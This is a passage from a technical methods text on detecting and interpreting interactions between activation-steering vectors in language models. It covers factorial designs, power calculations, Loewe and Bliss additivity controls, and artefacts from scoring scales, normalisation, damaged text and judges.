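$$I = (y_{AB} - y_A) - (y_B - y_0)$$

For agreement, the interaction is (45 − 50) − (30 − 20) = −15. The praise vector raises agreement by 10 points on its own but lowers it by 5 points when the agreement vector is also active. The agreement vector's effect falls from 30 points to 15 when the praise vector is added, which gives the same interaction of −15.

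If the effects were additive, the score with both vectors would be $y_A + y_B - y_0$, or 60. The actual score is 15 points lower, so the combination is sub-additive. Together, the vectors raise agreement by 25 points, while their separate effects add up to 40.

For praise, the contrast is (65 − 35) − (60 − 30) = 0. The praise vector weakens the agreement vector's effect, but the agreement vector does not change the praise vector's effect. An experimenter would need to score both behaviours to detect this asymmetry, which a gate account predicts and a single-mechanism account does not.

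A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor, and this average can hide an interaction. Here B raises agreement by 10 points in one condition and lowers it by 5 in the other, so its main effect is only 2.5 points. Researchers should therefore publish all four cell means.

The same analysis is often done as a regression:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_A x_A + \beta_B x_B + I\,x_A x_B$$

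The coefficients depend on how the researcher codes the switches $x_A$ and $x_B$. If 0 means absent and 1 means present, $\beta_A$ is 30, the effect of A without B. If the codes are −½ and ½, $\beta_A$ is 22.5, the main effect of A. The interaction coefficient is −15 under both of these codings but −3.75 if the codes are −1 and 1, so two papers can report different interactions for the same data.

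### Why interactions need more data

Suppose each cell has 100 independent responses with a standard deviation of 20. The mean of one cell then has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four such means, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = 4$$

A main effect compares 200 responses with another 200, so its standard error is only $\sqrt{20^2/200 + 20^2/200} = 2$. The agreement contrast of −15 is 3.75 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an interaction. The praise contrast of 0 is only weak evidence against an interaction, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 8.

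In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) explains why estimating an interaction can take much more data than estimating a main effect. If an interaction is half the size of a main effect and has twice the standard error, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

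An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. The estimates that did reach significance would average more than three times the interaction's true size.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction relative to the main effect. Gelman's 2023 post of the same name gives two other cases. If a treatment's effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the main effect and the interaction are both 20, and the factor is 4. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, and the same sample size is enough for both.

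Steering researchers often start from a two-cell experiment showing that vector A works. If vector B removes a fraction $d$ of A's effect, detecting that loss with the same power takes $2/d^2$ times as many responses per cell. That is twice as many if B eliminates the effect and eight times as many if B halves it. In an example from the statistics blog Data Colada, where the reduction is 70%, a two-cell study of 100 people becomes a four-cell study of 800.

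These calculations are most useful before the experiment. In the example above, the smallest interaction with an 80% chance of detection is about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 500 independent responses per cell.

### Repeated prompts and multiple tests

Running the same prompts in every cell usually improves precision. One prompt might score 40, 70, 50 and 65 in the four cells, and a harder one 0, 30, 10 and 25. The harder prompt scores 40 points lower in every cell, but the contrast is −15 for both. Calculating a contrast for each prompt and then averaging them cancels out these differences in difficulty.

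Two sources of noise remain. Prompts may differ in how strongly the vectors interact, with standard deviation $\tau$, and repeated answers to one prompt in one cell vary, with standard deviation $\omega$. With $P$ prompts and $K$ answers to each prompt per cell, the standard error of the average contrast is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{4\omega^2}{PK}}$$

If $\tau$ is 20 and $\omega$ is 15, then 100 prompts with one answer each give a standard error of 3.6. Using 25 prompts with four answers each requires the same number of answers but gives a standard error of 5.0. Adding more answers per prompt can't bring the 25-prompt design below 4.0, because it doesn't reduce the first term.

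Repeating each question still helps when a model's answers to it vary a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than variation between questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison of two models could detect was about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

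Treating the repeats as separate prompts makes the results look far too certain. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), each of 36 tasks had 13 replicates. The replicates were so similar that all 13 gave only as much information as one to five independent observations, depending on the model and the outcome. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ignoring such grouping can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

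The simplest remedy is to resample whole prompts, keeping all the answers to a prompt together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers vary less. Doing so can also change the behaviour under study.

The number of tests also grows quickly. Testing two behaviours at nine combinations of doses in three models gives 54 scores to compare. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the write-up. A researcher can avoid much of this correction by choosing one main contrast for each behaviour in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

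A significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't establish an interaction. Data Colada considers inferring one from this pattern a very common mistake. Suppose the agreement vector raises agreement by 8 points without the praise vector and by 5 points with it, each with a standard error of 2.8. Only the first effect is significant, but the interaction is −3 with a standard error of 4, which is compatible with no interaction.

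### Dose grids

A 2×2 design tests one dose of each vector. A grid crosses several doses of A with several doses of B and shows where in that range an interaction appears. Adding a middle dose to the agreement example might give these scores:

| | A at 0 | A at 0.5 | A at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0 | 20 | 38 | 50 |
| B at 0.5 | 25 | 43 | 53 |
| B at 1 | 30 | 45 | 45 |

Each block of four neighbouring cells has its own contrast. The contrast is 0 when both doses are low, −2 when only A is high, −3 when only B is high and −10 when both are high. These sum to −15, which is the contrast for the four corners of the whole grid. Two-thirds of the interaction comes from the block where the combined push is strongest and the text is most likely to degrade. If the interaction were spread evenly over the grid, excessive steering would be a less plausible explanation.

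The five extra cells don't make the overall estimate more precise, because with three evenly spaced doses, fitting a single product term $I\,\alpha_A\alpha_B$ after allowing for each vector's own dose curve uses only the four corners. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between estimating the contrast more precisely and learning more about its shape.

The grid should include small doses. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tried doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 in both directions and found that the effect was already at its maximum at 0.5. A grid made only of such doses can't show how two vectors combine, because one vector alone already produces the maximum effect. The length of the activation change that occurs without steering is a useful reference for choosing doses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026)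 rescales a vector to match the distance between the activations for a correct prompt and a shuffled one, then checks whether the vector still works.

Response curves can also reverse. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered along directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many simpler features. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. A strong push in either direction reduced this to 3% or less. Testing only one positive dose would have suggested that the feature suppresses disclaimers.

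### Three or more vectors

Three vectors need 2³ = 8 cells. The three-way interaction measures how much the interaction between A and B changes when C is added:

$$I_{ABC} = y_{ABC} - y_{AB} - y_{AC} - y_{BC} + y_A + y_B + y_C - y_0$$

The three-way interaction is easy to confuse with the total departure from additivity. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a factorial study of prompts, crosses three levels each of format, persona and urgency. It defines the three-way term as the observed score minus the baseline and the three separate effects, so the term also includes all the pairwise interactions.

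For example, suppose the baseline score is 20, each vector adds 10, and each pair of vectors has an interaction of −5. With all three vectors, the score is 20 + 30 − 15 = 35. The paper's formula gives an interaction of −15, but the true three-way interaction is zero because the three pairwise interactions account for the whole −15.

A full three-vector design measures pairwise interactions efficiently. With 100 responses in each of the eight cells, the interaction between any two vectors, averaged over the presence and absence of the third, has a standard error of 2.8. Three separate 2×2 experiments would use 1,200 responses instead of 800, and the standard error for each pair's interaction would be 4. The three-way interaction is much harder to measure, with a standard error of 5.7 in the full design.

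The number of cells doubles with each added vector. A full design for Van der Weij and colleagues' five behaviours would need 32 cells. The baseline, the five single vectors and the ten pairs need only 16 cells and give every pairwise contrast. This shorter design can't detect interactions among three or more vectors, and it measures each pair only when the other vectors are absent.

### Control cells

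Adding vector B to vector A usually makes the combined vector longer, and the larger change to the residual stream could itself alter the model's response. B may also do much the same thing as A, so that adding it amounts to raising A's dose. Pharmacologists have faced a similar problem for a century. To recognise an interaction between two drugs, they need to know what the drugs would do together if they didn't interact.

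*The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) traces the two main answers to their original papers. Siegfried Loewe's model from the 1920s applies to drugs that act on the same target, so adding B is like adding more of A. Chester Bliss's model, published in 1939, applies to drugs that act independently on different targets.

In Loewe's model, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the doses given together, and let $D_A(y)$ and $D_B(y)$ be the doses of each drug that would produce effect $y$ alone. The expected joint effect is the $y$ that satisfies

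$$\frac{x_A}{D_A(y)} + \frac{x_B}{D_B(y)} = 1$$

If B is the same drug as A, then $D_A$ and $D_B$ are identical and the equation reduces to $x_A + x_B = D_A(y)$, so the combination has the same effect as A alone at the summed dose. Pharmacologists call this a sham experiment. A researcher can run one with steering vectors by adding more of vector A in place of vector B.

In the worked example, the praise vector alone gives an agreement score of 30. Suppose the agreement vector gives the same score at a dose of 0.2. The control cell then uses the agreement vector at a dose of 1.2. If the control cell scores 52, Loewe's model predicts 52 for the two vectors together, which doesn't match the observed 45. If it scores 45, the agreement vector is past its peak, and the −15 interaction is no evidence that the praise vector does anything different from the agreement vector.

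Bliss's model multiplies the chances of surviving each drug. If the drugs alone kill fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the cells in a culture, together they should kill

$$p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_A p_B$$

We can apply the same method to the example by expressing each effect as a fraction of the 80 points between the baseline and the top of the scale. The agreement vector covers 0.375 of that distance and the praise vector 0.125. Bliss's model gives 0.453 for the two combined, or a score of 56. This is below the additive prediction of 60 because the agreement vector has already changed some of the answers that the praise vector would have changed. The prediction also depends on whether the effects are added in percentage points or on another scale, such as log-odds.

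Adding a random vector R tests the assumption that the vectors act independently. R should have the same length as B but no particular relation to either behaviour, so A's effect should be the same with or without it. If R weakens A as much as B does, the weakening isn't specific to praise.

This control needs two cells, R alone and A plus R. Suppose they score 20 and 46. The contrast for R is (46 − 50) − (20 − 20) = −4, so about 4 of the 15 points could be a general result of disturbing the model. Subtracting this from the contrast for B leaves

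$$(y_{AB} - y_B) - (y_{AR} - y_R) = (45 - 30) - (46 - 20) = -11$$

The cells for A alone and for neither vector cancel out. With 100 independent responses per cell, the standard error is still 4, though this doesn't include variation between random vectors.

The comparison needs more than one random vector, since some have large effects. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that read chest X-rays and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones. In several conditions, the chosen vector's effect on the score wasn't clearly distinguishable from the random vectors' effects. If a chosen vector were no better than random, it would still beat all 20 by chance 1 time in 21.

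Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results show how much the choice of control matters. They asked Qwen3-1.7B about soup, car engines and flat tyres while steering it with features related to philosophical language. Philosophical words appeared in 89% of the answers when they added three features together, and in none when they added one feature at the same coefficient. But the combined vector was almost twice as long as the single one, and doubling the single feature's coefficient raised its rate to 56%. Most of the combination's apparent advantage therefore came from stronger steering, and the text was badly repetitive in both cases.

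Subtracting the three features gave better evidence for a specific combined effect. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but replaced the ingredients with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with only 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the stream by a similar amount. Five other sets of three meaningful features, matched for length, produced no such codes in 360 answers. Those sets damaged the text in other ways, so they are a stricter comparison than random vectors for a claim about particular features.

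Loewe's model gives no clear prediction when the combined effect is larger than one of the drugs can produce at any dose, as *Searching for Drug Synergy in Complex Dose–Response Landscapes* points out. This can also happen in steering. If agreement never rises above 55 with the agreement vector alone but reaches 70 with both vectors, no "more A" cell can match the combined result, which is itself evidence that the praise vector isn't just a substitute for the agreement vector.

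The two models can also lead to different conclusions about whether an interaction exists. In *What is synergy?*, Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) note that Loewe's prediction tends to be higher than Bliss's when dose–response curves are steep and lower when they are flat. A group of pharmacologists agreed in 1992 that anyone reporting synergy should name the model they used. Tang and colleagues also warn against inferring a mechanism from whichever model fits. A pair of vectors that matches Loewe's prediction may share a mechanism, but the match doesn't prove it.

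### Demographic cues as factors

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used a factorial design in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* to study how hints about a user's identity combine. They put the hints in the conversation instead of injecting vectors, but the analysis raises most of the issues a steering experiment would. A user might mention a Kwanzaa celebration or use teenage slang, then ask for five film recommendations. Five models answered such requests across 50 scenarios.

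The design keeps the amount of each cue constant. For example, a mixed conversation has two turns with race cues and two with gender cues. The single-cue versions keep one pair of cues and replace the other with neutral remarks. Otherwise, a mixed conversation might contain only half as many race cues as the race-only conversation, and its weaker effect would look like an interaction.

The researchers measured behaviour by having GPT-4o label films as stereotypically associated with particular groups. They then checked whether one cue changed the effect of another. In Llama-3-8B, replacing cues for a White user with cues for a Black user raised the share of films with a race label by 0.264 when the other cues suggested a woman and by 0.096 when they suggested a man. The interaction contrast is the difference between these two increases, 0.168.

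Only 12 of 405 such contrasts remained significant after correction. Six were in Qwen3-14B, five in Llama-3-8B, one in Phi-4 and none in the other two models. Even this count may be too high, because Yan and colleagues corrected separately within each combination of model, cue pair and outcome. The fixed list of five films could also produce some of the interactions. If a film about race takes the place of one about gender, the two cues will interfere even if the model processes them separately.

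The paper's more prominent result is that behaviour was sub-additive in three models, where mixed cues caused a change 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the single-cue changes. The researchers measured change as the distance between the plot summaries of the recommended films and the summaries of those recommended in the neutral conversation. This sub-additivity doesn't show that the cues interacted, because a distance has no direction and is rarely zero when any words change.

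Suppose any change of wording moves the recommendations by 0.2, and each cue adds another 0.1. Each single-cue conversation then has a distance of 0.3, and the mixed conversation has a distance of 0.4. The additive prediction is 0.6, because summing the two single-cue distances counts the 0.2 wording effect twice. The mixed result therefore looks 33% too small, even though the cues' own effects add perfectly.

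Yan and colleagues also calculated the contrast used in the steering design, $M - P_A - P_B + N$, for the share of labelled films. Here $M$ is the mixed conversation, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the single-cue ones and $N$ is neutral. After correction, none of the 90 contrasts for the first cue in each pair was significant (the average was −0.0007), and three of the 90 for the second cue were. The evidence for a general sub-additive effect on behaviour is therefore much weaker than it appears from the 28 to 38% alone.

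This near-absence and the 12 significant contrasts are more closely related than the paper suggests. It treats them as compatible because they measure different kinds of interaction. But if the single-cue conversations are the same whichever cue they are compared with, the contrast of 0.168 can be computed by adding and subtracting four contrasts of the form $M - P_A - P_B + N$. The four can't all be exactly zero, but each could be as small as 0.042 and too small to detect on its own.

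Inside the models, the cues combined more simply. For each mixed conversation, Yan and colleagues took the difference between its activations and those of the neutral conversation, $\mathbf{v}_{AB}$, and tried to rebuild it from the differences for the two single-cue conversations:

$$\mathbf{v}_{AB} \approx a\,\mathbf{v}_A + b\,\mathbf{v}_B$$

Exact addition would give weights of 1 and 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. To measure the fit, the researchers divided the length of the unexplained remainder by the length of $\mathbf{v}_{AB}$ and subtracted the result from 1. The average fit across all models and pairs was 0.646, compared with 0.443 for the better single cue. A remainder of 35% in length is about 13% in squared length, the usual measure in statistics, so by that measure the two vectors account for most of the mixed difference.

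The paper also reports that two cues fitted better than one in all 6,185 cases, which is expected because an extra vector can't make a least-squares fit worse. A more informative test used single-cue vectors from a different scenario, which reduced the average fit to 0.095. Much of the additivity may therefore come from specific wording, since the mixed and single-cue conversations contain the same cue phrases. The result shows that the activations for two sets of remarks roughly add, but not that the models have separate, general directions for race and gender.

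### Decomposing the activations

Researchers can calculate the interaction directly in the activations as well as in behaviour. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, use a method called functional analysis of variance. For two factors, it divides the activation in each cell into four parts:

$$\mathbf{h}(x_A, x_B) = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{h}_{AB}$$

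Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all cells, $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are the average departures from it due to each factor, and $\mathbf{h}_{AB}$ is the remainder. This decomposition is exact and involves no fitting. The share of variation due to the interaction is the average squared length of $\mathbf{h}_{AB}$ divided by that of $\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}$. For the four agreement scores, the agreement vector accounts for 89% of the variation, the praise vector for 1% and their interaction for 10%.

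Arora and colleagues applied it to prompts with three months, such as "between January 13 and March 13" followed by "the same time as between May 13 and". The model has to compute the gap between the first two months and add it to the third. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between the first two months reflected that gap in the middle layers. From about layer 18, the interaction among all three months reflected the answer.

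Removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. The interactions between the other pairs of months were also neatly organised by the gap between the months, but removing them made almost no difference. An interaction in the activations can therefore be large and orderly without affecting the output.

To find where the interaction appears in a steering experiment, researchers can feed the model the same answer in every cell and calculate the interaction's share of the variation at each layer after the vectors are added. They can then subtract $\mathbf{h}_{AB}$ in each cell at the layer where the interaction appears and check whether the interaction in the next-token probabilities shrinks.

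## Telling a real interaction from an artefact

An interaction contrast can differ reliably from zero for reasons other than a relationship between the two constructs. The difference can come from the units of the score, the model's internal rescaling, damaged text, the judge or the answer format. These causes leave different patterns in the data, and researchers can test for several of them without rerunning the model.

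### The scale of the score

Suppose a model endorses false claims 50% of the time, and each of two vectors raises the rate to 80% when applied alone. Adding the effects in percentage points gives 110%, so the contrast must be negative. The alternative is to add them in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The baseline is then 0 and each vector adds 1.39, so both together should give 2.77, or 94%. If the model does endorse 94% of the claims, the contrast is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16 percentage points, but zero in log-odds.

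A larger sample doesn't help tell a real interaction from an artefact, because a nonlinear change of scale turns any additive pattern into an interaction once there is enough data to detect it. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) describes this problem for genes and environments.

In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions escape this problem. He imagined a memory experiment in which people in one condition seem to forget faster, judging by how often they answer correctly. Psychologists want to know the quality of the stored information, but they usually know only that better information gives more correct answers. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

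Only a crossover interaction, where the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor, survives every such change of scale. Stretching a scale can make an increase larger or smaller, but it can't turn the increase into a decrease. In the 94% example, each vector raises endorsement whether or not the other is present, so some change of scale would remove the interaction.

The earlier agreement and praise example is a crossover, because the praise vector raised agreement on its own but lowered it when the agreement vector was active. Establishing the crossover takes more data than establishing the contrast. The contrast of −15 was 3.75 standard errors from zero, but the drop in agreement from 50 to 45 was only 1.8 standard errors.

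*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the argument. A 2×2 design gives two main effects and an interaction, and the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. For this comparison, the size of the interaction is half the contrast. In the 94% example, the interaction is 8 points and both main effects are 22, so the interaction is the smallest and can't be interpreted. In the agreement example, the interaction is 7.5 points, which is larger than the praise vector's main effect of 2.5, so this rule doesn't exclude it.

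If a praise vector has no effect on agreement by itself but halves the agreement vector's effect, no change of scale can remove the interaction. But this argument depends on the praise vector's own effect being exactly zero. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such cases borderline. They classified 66 interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found that 4 were crossovers, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. When they showed 100 psychology students and academics a removable interaction, only four recognised the problem.

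It doesn't help to know that the curve is S-shaped, because such a curve is steep in some places and flat in others. Researchers need its exact form. For yes-or-no answers, there is some evidence that log-odds is the right scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined a steering vector with examples in the prompt. They treat steering as changing the prior odds that the model should answer as a given persona $c$, and the examples $x$ as evidence for that persona. By Bayes' rule, the two add in log-odds:

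$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here $c'$ means any behaviour that doesn't fit the persona. Across five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, this equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out answer probabilities. This makes log-odds a reasonable default for such questions, but it doesn't show that two vectors add in log-odds, because the study used only one vector at a time.

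*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (2026) recommends log-odds as the default scale for outcomes between 0 and 1, and checking the result on a second scale when the right scale is uncertain. The same approach is sensible for steering. A judge's score from 0 to 100 has no natural scale, so for such scores only a crossover is safe evidence of a real interaction.

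### Scores that rise and then fall

Loftus's rule assumes that the score always rises with the thing it measures, and steering can violate this assumption. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as steering strength increases, the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Their proof uses a much simplified transformer in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and each context contains only one concept. Experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions.

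A single mechanism can produce a crossover, in which each vector's effect changes direction when the other is present. Suppose two vectors increase agreement equally, and the next word is "perhaps", "yes" or "absolutely". Let the softmax exponents for the three words be 0, −1 + 2$m$ and −4 + 4$m$, where $m$ is the number of vectors applied. The probability of "yes" is 27% with no vector, 58% with either one, and 27% again with both, because "absolutely" is then the most likely word. Scoring only "yes" therefore gives a crossover, with an interaction contrast of −62 points (27 − 58 − 58 + 27). Scoring "yes" and "absolutely" together gives 28% with no vector, 79% with one and 99% with both, so there is no crossover.

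Studies that count a marker word or fixed phrase are the most prone to this error. They can avoid it by scoring the whole behaviour and checking that the score keeps rising with each vector's dose across the range the combination covers.

### Normalisation

Before each attention or feed-forward step, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and vector A, at right angles to it, has length 5. After rescaling, A's share of the total is

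$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} = 0.447$$

Adding vector B, also of length 5 and at right angles to both, makes the stream longer and reduces A's share:

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2}} = 0.408$$

The next step therefore receives 9% less of A, even though B is unrelated to A. Adding A reduces B's share by the same percentage. The loss is only 0.5% when the vectors are a tenth as long as the activation, but 18% when they are as long as the activation. If B instead points directly against the existing activation, it shortens that activation from 10 to 5, and A's share rises to 0.707.

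Normalisation does limit steering in real models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors added after layers 23 and 24 worked worse than vectors at neighbouring layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced the weaker effect at layer 24 to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained for the point just after that step recovered most of the effect. That experiment used one vector at a time, so it doesn't show how much two vectors weaken each other through normalisation.

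The interaction may be an artefact of normalisation if both vectors' effects weaken equally, or if the loss is similar when a random vector of the same length replaces B. A more direct test is to save the rescaling factors from the unsteered run and reuse them in all four cells, feeding the model the same text in each. The later normalisation steps then can't adjust to the added length. If the contrast in next-token probabilities disappears, normalisation was probably the cause.

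As with cross-effects, random vectors can be too weak a control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model, and they did almost nothing at the natural length. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length worked at least as well as the vector built for the task, while a random direction had about a third of that vector's effect. In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked. The controls should therefore include vectors for several unrelated traits, all as long as B.

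Some papers, such as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), set the dose as a fraction of the activation's length. This makes the expected loss from normalisation easy to calculate, but it can create an interaction when two vectors are added one after the other. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the relative dose is 0.5. The first vector then has length 5. If it is perpendicular to the activation, adding it makes the activation 11.2 long, so the second vector has length 5.6 instead of 5. Measuring the length once, before adding either vector, avoids this.

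The choice of layers can also affect additivity. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) combined two ways of redirecting a model's attention. When the two acted at nearby layers, their joint gain was 95.8% of the sum of their separate gains in Gemma 3 and 118.5% in Qwen 3. When they acted at distant layers, it was 79.4% and 70.0%. Moving an intervention also meant choosing different attention heads, so distance may not be the only cause. An interaction that changes sign when the layers change is poor evidence about whether traits are separate.

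### Ceilings, floors and damaged text

If a judge's score is 60 without steering, 95 with either vector and 98 with both, the contrast is −32, mostly because the scale ends at 100. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceilings and floors as an extreme case of the scale problem. Converting to log-odds can't fully solve this problem, because it magnifies small errors near the ends of the scale. The step from 98% to 99.5% is as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 80%, but with 200 responses it is only a change from four exceptions to one.

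A moderate baseline alone isn't enough to prevent this. The additive prediction for the joint cell should also lie well inside the scale. If it doesn't, using lower doses or harder prompts is better than correcting the results afterwards.

Damaged text is harder to handle, because the joint cell can contain far more of it than the single-vector cells. Discarding the damaged answers biases the result. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers in the joint cell would have endorsed a false claim, but heavy steering garbles 40 of those and none of the other 20. That leaves 40 endorsements and 20 non-endorsements, so the measured rate is 67% instead of 80%, and discarding answers has by itself created a contrast of −13 points.

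A simple check is to report the share of damaged answers in every cell and calculate the contrast twice, first counting all the damaged answers as endorsements and then counting none of them. In this example, the joint rate would be 80% in the first calculation and 40% in the second. If the sign of the contrast differs between the two, the data don't establish an interaction.

Halving both doses in every cell is a better test. If an interaction grows with the product of the doses, halving both should cut it to a quarter, say from −16 to −4. An interaction caused by collapsing text should disappear almost completely. But measuring an effect a quarter as large with the same relative precision takes 16 times as much data.

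A relative dose that is safe at one layer may be unsafe at another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the residual stream of a 2-billion-parameter model had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

### How far the theory of unstable composition carries

Zhou (2026) tries to explain why adding features together eventually breaks a representation in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and adding some features slightly activates others. In a linear network, some of these accidental activations would be positive and others negative, so they would tend to average out. A ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps only the positive ones. Zhou argues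 that the resulting errors build up, and that the accidental activations overwhelm the intended ones above a critical density of active features.

The theory has little bearing on a pair of vectors. Zhou's experiment used a vision-language model with 4,096 dimensions and about 40 active features per token. Two more features would raise the density (active features divided by dimensions) from 0.98% to 1.03%. A difference-in-means vector may contain many features, so the true increase could be larger. Zhou also took the features from pictures of simple coloured objects and measured unintended feature activations, not text quality.

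The mathematics also has gaps. Zhou's formula for the critical density requires two positive terms to sum to about 1. With eight features per dimension, as in the experiment, the second term alone is more than 5, so the formula has no solution. There is also an error in the proof that chance overlaps between features increase the errors. It treats the square root as convex, but the square root is concave, which reverses the inequality.

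The basic point about clipping still holds, and it implies another artefact. If accidental activations average zero and have a spread of $\sigma$, a ReLU raises their average to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Two unrelated vectors with equal spreads have a combined spread of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so their combined average is 1.41 times that of one vector instead of twice. This looks sub-additive even though the vectors are unrelated. Many current models use smoother functions than a ReLU, and Zhou expects a softer version of the effect in them. Other vectors of the same length would also produce the effect, so the control for normalisation covers it too.

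### Length, judges and room in the answer

Suppose vector A raises the chance that a sentence contains praise from 5% to 15%, and vector B only lengthens answers from four sentences to eight. If sentences are independent, the share of answers with any praise is 19% with neither vector, 48% with A, 34% with B and 73% with both. The contrast is about +10 points, although B doesn't change the chance that a given sentence contains praise.

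Scoring only the first four sentences of every answer removes this artefact. This is safer than adjusting statistically for length, because steering affects length. Capping generated tokens is not a substitute, since it may cut off a correction at the end of a long answer while leaving shorter answers whole.

Judges can let their rating of one trait influence their rating of another. If a judge takes 15 points off honesty whenever an answer is flattering, the flattery vector will have a false cross-effect on honesty, but no false interaction, because the deduction is the same with and without the honesty vector. A false interaction appears if the deduction depends on what else the answer says. For example, a judge may give less credit for admitting a fault when praise surrounds the admission, so flattery lowers the honesty score only in answers that admit a fault.

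The four kinds of bicycle reply used earlier to build vectors can expose this. A researcher writes one sentence that sides with the user, one that mentions the brakes, and a neutral replacement of similar length for each, then combines them in all four ways. The sentence about the brakes is identical in both replies that contain it, so any reliable interaction in the honesty scores comes from the judge. Scoring each trait in a separate call or adding a second judge may reduce the problem. *ORBIT* used a second judge to check one full set of its results.

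Short answers can also force two traits to compete, and multiple-choice questions are the extreme case. In a one-sentence reply, praise may leave no room for a correction, even if the model would give both in a longer reply. Both traits then score lower when the vectors are applied together than when each is applied alone. If lack of room was the cause, allowing five sentences or asking about each trait in a separate prompt should restore both traits. Traits that still suppress each other in long answers are more likely to interact inside the model.

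### Interactions that cancel across prompts

An average contrast of zero can hide large interactions. Suppose a praise vector adds 20 points to an agreement vector's effect when users discuss their own work and subtracts 20 when they discuss someone else's. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the average is zero.

The researcher can tell whether the interaction varies between prompts from the spread of the contrasts. If answers to the same prompt in the same cell vary with a standard deviation of 15, and each prompt has four answers per cell, random variation alone gives the contrasts a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 \times 15^2/4} = 15$. If the observed standard deviation is 25, the interaction must vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25^2 - 15^2} = 20$. The researcher can then look for what distinguishes the prompts and test the explanation on new ones.

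Differences between prompts can also be a scale artefact. If two vectors each multiply the odds of endorsement by four and don't interact in log-odds, prompts with a 50% baseline have a contrast of −16 points, as before. Prompts with a 5% baseline go to 17% with either vector and 46% with both, a contrast of +16. The average contrast is zero, and the large spread comes entirely from the difference in baselines.

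Converting to log-odds after pooling the prompts can cause the opposite error. Suppose half the prompts have a 5% baseline and half a 95% baseline, and each vector multiplies the odds by 19. The pooled rates are 50%, 75%, 75% and 97%, which give a contrast of +1.5 in log-odds, although the contrast is zero for every individual prompt. Calculating log-odds separately for each prompt from the model's next-token probabilities avoids this error, as does fitting a regression with a separate baseline for each prompt.

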